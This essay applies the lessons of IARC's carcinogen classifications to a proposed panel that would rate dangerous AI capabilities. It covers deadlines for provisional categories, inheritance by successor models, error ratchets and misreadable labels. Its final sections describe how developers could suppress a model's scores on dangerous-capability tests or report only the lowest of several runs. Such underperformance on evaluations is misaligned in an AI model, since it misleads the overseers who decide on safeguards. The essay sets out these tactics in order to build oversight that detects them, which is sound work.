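A provisional classification needs a deadline. Without one, nobody has much reason to finish the tests, and people gradually start to treat the precaution as a finding. Anthropic seems never to have published a final decision on whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold. In the spring of 2026, the company concluded that a different model, Mythos Preview, had likely crossed the threshold, by then renamed CB-1.

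It is hard to decide what should happen to a provisional category if the deadline passes without an answer. If the safeguards end automatically, a developer can get rid of them by delaying the tests. If the category becomes permanent, a guess becomes an official finding without being checked.

The panel can avoid both problems by letting the category and the safeguards end separately. At the deadline, it applies the table to whatever evidence exists and confirms the provisional category if the evidence supports it. Otherwise the provisional category lapses, and the panel assigns the one that the evidence does support. The safeguards stay until the model meets the standard for being cleared. The developer then has a reason to pay for good tests, and the published category reflects only what is known.

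The deadline should depend on how long the tests take. OpenAI settled its doubts about Astra's hacking skills in less than a month, so three months seems generous for most claims about cyberattacks. Laboratory trials take much longer. Active Site's participants worked for eight weeks, not counting recruitment and analysis, and Götting thinks researchers might manage such a trial once a year but not for every new model. A year would be reasonable for claims that depend on a laboratory trial, with a single extension if the trial is already under way.

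If a newer model replaces the old one before the deadline, the panel can't assume the question no longer matters, because people may still have copies of the old model, especially if the developer published it for anyone to download.

### What a successor inherits

Götting imagines a team finishing a large uplift trial two months before developers release a new generation of models. A commenter on his article suggests that if models only get more capable and one of them showed uplift, the next presumably will too. The remaining question would be whether the safeguards still work.

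The evidence mostly supports this for each company's best models. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol outscored the older o3, and GPT-5.6 Sol's successors solved a cyber range that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved.

A newer model can be less capable than an older one. Claude Opus 5 came out after Mythos 5 but did worse in the long protein-design experiment. Companies also release smaller, cheaper models that are newer but weaker than their best ones. And the filtering experiments show that a developer can leave dangerous knowledge out of a new model, at least until someone trains it back in.

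IARC has a similar problem with occupations. The chemicals painters use change, so a decades-old study of painters may not describe the job today. IARC therefore noted in its 1991 rules that the evaluation of an occupation depends on how much the exposure varies over time and place, and told experts to focus it as narrowly as the data allow.

The table for combining evidence already rates a capability "probable" if a close relative of the model is established or probable. Read literally, this would let a category pass through ten generations without anyone testing a single successor. If each new model has a 95% chance of keeping the capability, and a model that lacks it doesn't pass it on, the chance that the fifth successor still has it is

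0.95⁵ = 0.77

A successor model should inherit a category only from a model that has its own evidence, and the inherited category should last no longer than a provisional one. The panel should mark the category as inherited so that readers don't mistake a change from "established" to "probable" for a reduction in hazard.

For AI systems that act alone, the shorter table gives only "possible" to an untested model that is closely related to a tested one. In the worked example, GPT-6 Astra was rated "established" for attacks on small, weakly defended networks. To rate GPT-6.2 Astra for the same attacks, the panel would first ask OpenAI what it had changed, because a shared name doesn't show that the two models are closely related. If the changes were small, GPT-6.2 Astra would start at "possible". AISI's result on a harder network would raise it to "probable", and a second team's test could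 raise it to "established".

A developer that wants to drop an inherited category early should have to show what it removed from the new model, and that the capability stays weak after serious attempts to restore it. A lower benchmark score isn't enough because, as Götting points out, a company could suppress a model's performance on a test of dangerous capabilities while the underlying capability kept growing.

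A finding that a capability is "probably absent" can carry over to a version of the model that differs only in its safeguards, because the underlying model is the same, but it shouldn't carry over to a more capable successor.

### Do these rules create a ratchet?

These rules make it easier to move a capability up than down. Critics could reasonably worry that mistaken upgrades will therefore accumulate until nearly every capability is "probable" or "established" and the categories no longer help anyone decide which capabilities need attention.

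IARC seems to add agents to Group 1 more often than it removes them. When it reviewed all the agents in Group 1 in 2008 and 2009, it moved only one down, human papillomavirus type 66. Since then, according to IARC (2026), it has added 24 agents to Group 1, and the evidence on several agents in Group 2A has become strong enough that they might be added too.

These numbers don't prove that the system is biased. Some of the 24 may never have been in a lower group. Group 1 requires very strong evidence, so few classifications there should turn out to be mistakes. IARC tends to review agents when there is new reason for suspicion, which makes upward moves more likely even if the rules are fair. Samet and colleagues found that, after nearly fifty years of evaluations, only slightly more than half of the agents IARC had evaluated were in Groups 1, 2A or 2B. A strong bias toward upward moves would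 probably have left fewer in Group 3.

Moving AI capabilities into higher categories may also be correct, because the models are improving. A panel that measures models against a fixed baseline, as OpenAI does with the tools available in 2021, should expect most changes to be upward.

But the worry is justified if downgrades are almost impossible. Suppose many models lack a capability, and each review has a 5% chance of wrongly moving one of them up. If nothing ever moves down, 40% of them will be in the wrong category after ten reviews. If each review also has a 50% chance of correcting an earlier mistake, the share in the wrong category levels off at

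0.05 / (0.05 + 0.50) = 9%

If the chance of correction is only 20%, the error rate levels off at 20%. A panel can therefore ask for more evidence before a downgrade without errors accumulating, as long as downgrades happen when they should.

Classification mistakes matter more for AI than for chemicals because a new model can inherit its predecessor's category. A mistake about one model could spread to all its successors, while a mistake about a chemical usually affects only that chemical. Requiring each inherited category to expire limits how far a mistake can spread.

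The panel should also let developers request a downgrade, and it should answer within a fixed time, as it would for an alarming new result. Each year, it could pick a few of its higher-category decisions at random and ask reviewers who took no part in them to judge the evidence again without being told the original category. If the new reviewers regularly choose a lower category, the panel has been moving capabilities up too easily or leaving them in the higher categories too long.

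## How a classification can mislead its readers

On 26 October 2015, IARC announced that it had put processed meat, such as ham and sausages, in Group 1, alongside tobacco smoking and asbestos. FoodBev, a trade publication, quotes a headline that followed: "processed meats rank alongside smoking as cancer causes". IARC's experts had good evidence for their decision, including more than 400 studies with data on processed meat, but the headline badly exaggerated the danger.

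A panel on AI capabilities can expect similar headlines, but it can choose wording and procedures that make people less likely to misread its verdicts.

### A hazard read as a risk

According to WHO's *Cancer* (2015), a set of questions and answers about the classification of processed meat as carcinogenic, eating 50 grams of it every day raises the risk of colorectal cancer by about 18%. If 50 people in 1,000 would otherwise get the disease, eating that much ham every day would add about nine more cases. Someone who hears only that ham causes cancer may wrongly conclude that eating it will probably make them ill.

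The title of the *Monographs* probably led some readers to confuse hazard with risk. Until 2019, IARC described the series as an evaluation of "carcinogenic risks". It then changed this to the identification of "carcinogenic hazards".

Readers can mistake "Critical" for a description of the chatbot on their phone, when testers measured the level on a version that almost never refuses. They can also make the opposite mistake and ignore a hazard rated "limited". A model that writes fraudulent emails could do more total harm than one that might help with a weapon, because far more people would use it for fraud.

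A panel should state the hazard level and the condition of the safeguards in the same sentence. If it also publishes a risk assessment, it should use different words for the levels on each scale. Readers are likely to confuse "high hazard" with "high risk" if a press release calls both "high".

### One category, very different dangers

Boobis, Cohen and colleagues point out in *Classification schemes for carcinogenicity based on hazard-identification have become outmoded* (2016) that IARC's Group 1, which includes processed meat, also contains sulfur mustard, the chemical weapon known as mustard gas. They ask whether people should therefore treat ham and mustard gas with the same caution. They also quote the charity Cancer Research UK, which compared IARC's method to putting banana skins and cars in one category because both definitely cause accidents.

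WHO's estimates of cancer deaths show how much the groups leave out:

| Agent | IARC group | Estimated cancer deaths a year worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| Tobacco smoking | 1 | About 1 million |
| Air pollution | 1 | More than 200,000 |
| Processed meat | 1 | About 34,000 |
| Red meat | 2A | About 50,000, if it does cause cancer |

Smoking kills about 29 times as many people as processed meat, partly because of how many people smoke and how much they smoke. Dana Loomis of IARC gave a different comparison, telling Euronews (2015) that the risk from smoking is about ten times larger. Either difference is large enough that a headline about danger shouldn't group the two together.

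Red meat is in a lower group than processed meat because the evidence that it causes cancer is weaker. If red meat does cause cancer, it might cause more deaths than processed meat, so the order of the groups can't serve even as a rough ranking of danger.

Giving AI capabilities a separate hazard level avoids the worst of this, although each level still covers a wide range. If "severe" runs from thousands of deaths to just under a million, the death tolls from two severe capabilities could differ several hundredfold. The panel should publish its estimated range of possible harm next to each capability's hazard level. It should also sort any published list by hazard level first and evidence category second, because most readers will assume the top entries are the most dangerous.

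### "Probably" and "possibly" read as probabilities

In ordinary speech, "probably" means more likely than not, so a reader could reasonably take "probably carcinogenic" to mean that the chance the agent causes cancer is above 50%, although IARC attaches no number to the word. Some may even think that the agent will probably give them cancer.

Krause and colleagues pointed out in the 1990s that people can misread even a precisely defined term if the definition doesn't match how they already use the word. Schachtman (2026), a critique of IARC published by a legal advocacy group, has sections titled "Non-Probable Probabilities" and "Everything Is Possible". The second title is fair, since in everyday use "possible" rules out almost nothing. Readers may react to a "possible" hazard with anything from indifference to panic.

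When a panel uses "probable" and "possible" as categories for AI, readers can invent their own numbers for them. Hardly anyone would understand new terms such as "two-stream evidence", so it seems better to keep the familiar words, define them wherever they appear, and publish the range of the members' own estimates. A reader who sees "probable (members' estimates ranged from 45% to 90%)" is less likely to invent a number.

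Research on how the public understands IARC's groups seems scarce. *Mind the uncertainties*, a Swedish survey, examined how people perceive cancer risks from factors with limited or inconclusive evidence. This is related, but people can judge such factors without having seen the group names. A panel could test its wording cheaply by showing a draft verdict to a few hundred people and asking which of several conclusions follow from it. If a third think "possible" means "unlikely", the panel should rewrite the draft.

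### "Not classifiable" read as safe

By 2015, IARC had considered 970 agents and put 504 of them (52%) in Group 3, "not classifiable" (Pearce, Blair and colleagues, *IARC Monographs*, 2015). Anyone who takes that label to mean "safe" therefore misreads about half of the list.

This mistake is easy to make because people expect each group in a ranked list to be less worrying than the one above it, and Group 3 has been at the bottom since IARC abolished the group for probable non-carcinogens.

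Jasper Götting warns in his article for SecureBio that people might take a study that found no uplift to mean "no risk," even when the study's design couldn't have detected the risk. A "not classifiable" rating can be misread in the same way. The claim that GPT-6 Astra can take over a hardened network defended by a security team gets this rating because neither AISI nor Irregular reported testing it. A company with a good security team might wrongly find the rating reassuring.

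A panel should list the capabilities it cannot classify separately from the ranked categories and give the reason for each one, so that readers know what work is still needed. A capability that nobody has tested needs a test, but if two good trials disagree, someone needs to work out why.

### A finding stretched to other models, people or tools

The American Chemistry Council (2018) argued that a cancer hazard can depend on the dose and on how the substance enters the body, and it asked IARC to reflect this in its classifications. It used the example of ethanol, which causes cancer when people drink a lot of it over many years but not when they spill some on their hands. The Council represents chemical companies, which would benefit from narrower classifications, but its example is sound. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can already describe a chemical as carcinogenic by one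 route of exposure and not likely to be carcinogenic by another.

The result of an AI capability test depends on the model version, the person using it and the tools available, but a short label leaves these out. If a newspaper reports that "Model X can help make a virus", readers may apply the finding to the company's other models, or to people with much more or less training than the study's participants.

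The mistake can also lead people to dismiss good evidence. Götting describes a case in which a study shows uplift for novices, but officials ignore it because they worry about people with some experience. The result is still relevant to the officials' question because help for novices makes help for semi-experts more plausible, though it doesn't settle the question.

*Environment and cancer*, an article sympathetic to IARC, acknowledges that a label is an inadequate basis for decisions without a full account of the evidence. Few people read the full account, so the panel should put the most important conditions in the name of the verdict, for example "established for GPT-6 Astra on small, weakly defended networks, starting from inside". The name is awkward, but a journalist who shortens it will at least have seen the conditions they are leaving out.

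### What the list leaves out

According to *The Science and Practice of Carcinogen Identification and Evaluation*, IARC selects agents that people are exposed to and for which there is already some evidence or suspicion of cancer. Pearce and colleagues call these agents a "highly select group".

Readers of a classification can overestimate how common a hazard is, or assume that anything unlisted is safe. Suppose 100 out of 10,000 chemicals cause cancer, and an agency reviews and lists the 200 most suspicious ones, 60 of which are carcinogens. Some readers might conclude that 30% of all chemicals cause cancer, when the true figure is 1%. Others might assume that any chemical not on the list is safe, although 40 carcinogens are missing from it.

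The gaps in testing can be very large. Krause and colleagues quote a 1995 estimate that researchers had tested only 7,000 of more than five million known chemicals for carcinogenicity.

Biology and hacking would probably dominate a list of AI capabilities, because developers' policies name them and evaluators have built tests for them. A capability that nobody had thought to test would be missing, however dangerous it was. The list would also make secretive companies look safer. If one developer lets outsiders test its models and another refuses, only the first will have worrying entries beside its name.

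To correct for this, a panel should publish a second list of the models and capabilities it considered but did not review, with reasons such as "the developer refused access". It could also invite nominations from the public, as IARC has done since 2003. The American Chemistry Council would like IARC to score candidates by a set formula, which would at least let outsiders see why one agent was chosen over another. A panel on AI could score candidates too, but it should keep some places for capabilities that score low only because nobody has studied them.

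### Two verdicts on glyphosate

In 2015, IARC classified the weedkiller glyphosate as probably carcinogenic. Boobis and colleagues collected the conclusions of three other bodies, which seem to contradict it:

| Body | Conclusion about glyphosate | What the conclusion covers |
|---|---|---|
| IARC, 2015 | Probably carcinogenic to humans | Whether it can cause cancer under some circumstances |
| European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), 2015 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic hazard | The hazard itself |
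| Joint FAO/WHO Meeting on Pesticide Residues, 2016 | Unlikely to pose a carcinogenic risk through food | Traces that people eat |
| EPA, 2016 (proposed) | Not likely to be carcinogenic at doses relevant to health | The doses used to assess risk |

Some of the disagreement arose because the agencies were answering different questions. A substance could cause cancer at high doses and be harmless as a trace in bread, so IARC's verdict is compatible with those of the pesticide meeting and the EPA. But IARC and EFSA did disagree, because EFSA's conclusion was also about the hazard.

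They also differed over which studies to trust. Scientists from IARC's review accused EFSA of relying too heavily on industry studies that the public couldn't read, and on a limited set of tests. Boobis and colleagues reply that the law requires pesticide companies to supply these studies, that the studies follow international protocols, and that regulators see the raw data. IARC generally leaves such studies out unless they become public. IARC's *Perfluorooctanoic acid (PFOA) and perfluorooctanesulfonic acid (PFOS)* (2025) explains that this promotes transparency and prevents experts from citing premature results.

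This history of the dispute comes from IARC's critics and stops in 2016. But both sides have a point. Unpublished industry studies may be very careful, but outsiders can't check them.

An AI panel that sees confidential records may classify a capability differently from a body that sees only public ones, and readers won't know whether the confidential records explain the difference. The panel should therefore publish two categories, one based on all the evidence and one based on the public evidence alone. Readers could then see whether the confidential evidence changed the category and, if it did, ask about that evidence.

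The panel should also explain any disagreement with another body by stating what question each one asked, which studies it used and how it graded them. Otherwise readers may see a conflict where none exists. For example, OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra and a panel's "possible" would look contradictory in a headline, even though the first rates how severe the harm could be and the second rates how strong the evidence is.

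### Is hazard-only classification out of date?

Boobis and colleagues want to replace classifications like IARC's, not just explain them better. They trace the method to the 1970s, when scientists expected to find fairly few carcinogens and remove them from use. When researchers then gave animals very high doses of many chemicals, about half the chemicals caused tumours. So did about 60% of the medicines tested this way, although regulators have judged them safe for people.

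They also object to the consequences of classification. European law bars pesticides in its top two cancer categories, even where a risk assessment might find their use safe. Alarming labels can also lead companies to drop useful products and scientists to spend years on a settled question. And if too many agents enter the top category, people stop taking the category seriously.

They would rather combine potency, exposure and the way a chemical causes cancer in one judgment. The same ten researchers later developed their own scheme in *A new approach to the classification of carcinogenicity* (Doe, Boobis and colleagues, 2022), where they call a simple choice between "carcinogenic" and "not carcinogenic" the least useful kind of classification.

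One of the ten people who wrote the 2016 paper worked for Syngenta, a pesticide manufacturer. This is a good reason to check their claims, and at least one is exaggerated. They write that warning flags are "never removed", but IARC moved saccharin from Group 2B to Group 3 in 1999.

Food Packaging Forum's *IARC replies to critiques* reports that in 2017 Loomis and other IARC staff accused their critics of confusing the scientific evaluation of a hazard with the political task of managing it. They argued that an agent must be shown to cause cancer before anyone can decide what to do about it. They also noted that studies of people already reflect real exposures, unlike high-dose experiments on rats. In their view, insisting on a full risk assessment before taking any action is a political position, not a scientific one.

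The campaign group ChemSec argues in Food Packaging Forum's *Hazard based management of chemicals* that requests for more data can delay a decision, and that the result of a risk assessment can depend on which data go into it.

The critics replied to Loomis and colleagues that IARC's method encourages governments to skip risk assessment. They suggested that IARC let regulators handle well-studied products that need official approval. Food Packaging Forum notes that the critics didn't say who would decide when a product has been studied well enough.

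IARC's defenders seem right that the evidence about a hazard should be judged separately from exposure. If the classification also depended on exposure, it would change whenever people's habits did, and nobody could tell whether the evidence had changed. The critics are right that a classification shouldn't lead automatically to a ban, but European pesticide law creates that link. IARC makes no recommendations on regulation.

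The dispute matters for AI because developers' policies work much like the European rule. A company applies safeguards once it judges that a model has crossed a capability threshold. This approach is easier to defend for a new pathogen than for fraudulent emails, because waiting for a full risk assessment is dangerous when a mistake could kill thousands of people and nobody can estimate the risk well. For milder harms, a panel should use the category to trigger a risk assessment and base the safeguards on the result. Boobis and colleagues might accept some of this, since they see hazard classification as useful for a quick early warning that later work refines.

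### When a category costs money

A developer may lose months of sales if its model crosses a threshold, so it has a reason to want a score just below that threshold. Götting warns that the gap between a model's score and its real ability may grow as test results begin to determine safety tiers. Companies in other industries have cheated on tests for similar reasons. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

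A developer doesn't need to sabotage a test to benefit from it. Suppose the threshold is 50%, the model's true score is 52%, and chance typically moves a result up or down by 3 points (one standard error). A single run then has about a 25% chance of landing below the threshold. If the developer runs the test five times and reports only the lowest score, the chance rises to

1 − 0.75⁵ ≈ 76%

The panel could treat any score above 44%, two standard errors below the threshold, as a pass. The chance that the lowest of five runs falls below 44% is only about 2%. But a model with a true score of 45%, which is below the threshold, would usually trigger safeguards it doesn't need. A record of every run would be better, because the panel could then use the average.

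Götting's example of a company that suppresses a dangerous score is hypothetical. Several real decisions have left room for doubt, but none shows that a developer manipulated a result. In its report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold that looked impossible to reach. Shortly before releasing Claude Opus 5, the company judged it less capable than Mythos 5, partly on the basis of three attempts at one experiment. It also reworded CB-2, which may have made that level harder to reach. Each decision has an innocent explanation, and outsiders can't easily tell whether it is the true one. OpenAI, by contrast, gave Astra its highest cybersecurity rating, although a lower one would have been more convenient.

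Assessors can come under pressure too. Employees who run tests a week before a planned release know which answer their managers are hoping for. Panel members may also feel pressure to be cautious, because clearing a model that later helps to cause a disaster would attract far more attention than keeping needless safeguards on a harmless one.

Critics have made a similar accusation against IARC, claiming that scientists who have studied an agent gain from a verdict that makes their own research look important. Pearce and colleagues, a group of 124 scientists, reply that such people are usually a minority in a Working Group and are unpaid, and say they know of no evidence for the charge. Their reply is fairly reassuring, but many of the 124 had served on Working Groups themselves, so they are less neutral judges of the groups' fairness than outsiders would be.

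For AI, the people who grade the evidence should finish before they learn what safeguards the category would trigger or when the developer hopes to release the model. A different group should choose the safeguards. Adding safeguards in several small steps would also help, because a developer gains much less from a score two points lower if the next step takes a week instead of a year.

The panel can also look for suspicious patterns across developers. If twelve models score between 45% and 50% on a test with a 50% threshold and only one scores between 50% and 55%, something is probably wrong. The models should then take a new test with a threshold that the developers don't know.

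### A model statement

Journalists often quote only the start of a statement, so the first sentence should contain the model version, the tools, the people and the outcome. The following statement describes an invented model and trial:

> Model X 2.1, with web search and no safeguards, may at least double the share of untrained biology graduates who can produce a harmless test virus. The hazard level is severe because a dangerous virus made the same way could kill thousands. The evidence category is "possible". One independent trial found a doubling, but only 15 people succeeded. "Possible" describes the evidence and is not a probability. Other "possible" capabilities may be more or less dangerous. The panel has not estimated the risk from the public version, which has safeguards. Nobody has tested the model with experts or laboratory robots, so its effect with them is unknown. Later versions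 need their own review. Capabilities missing from the panel's list may also be dangerous. The next review is in June 2027.
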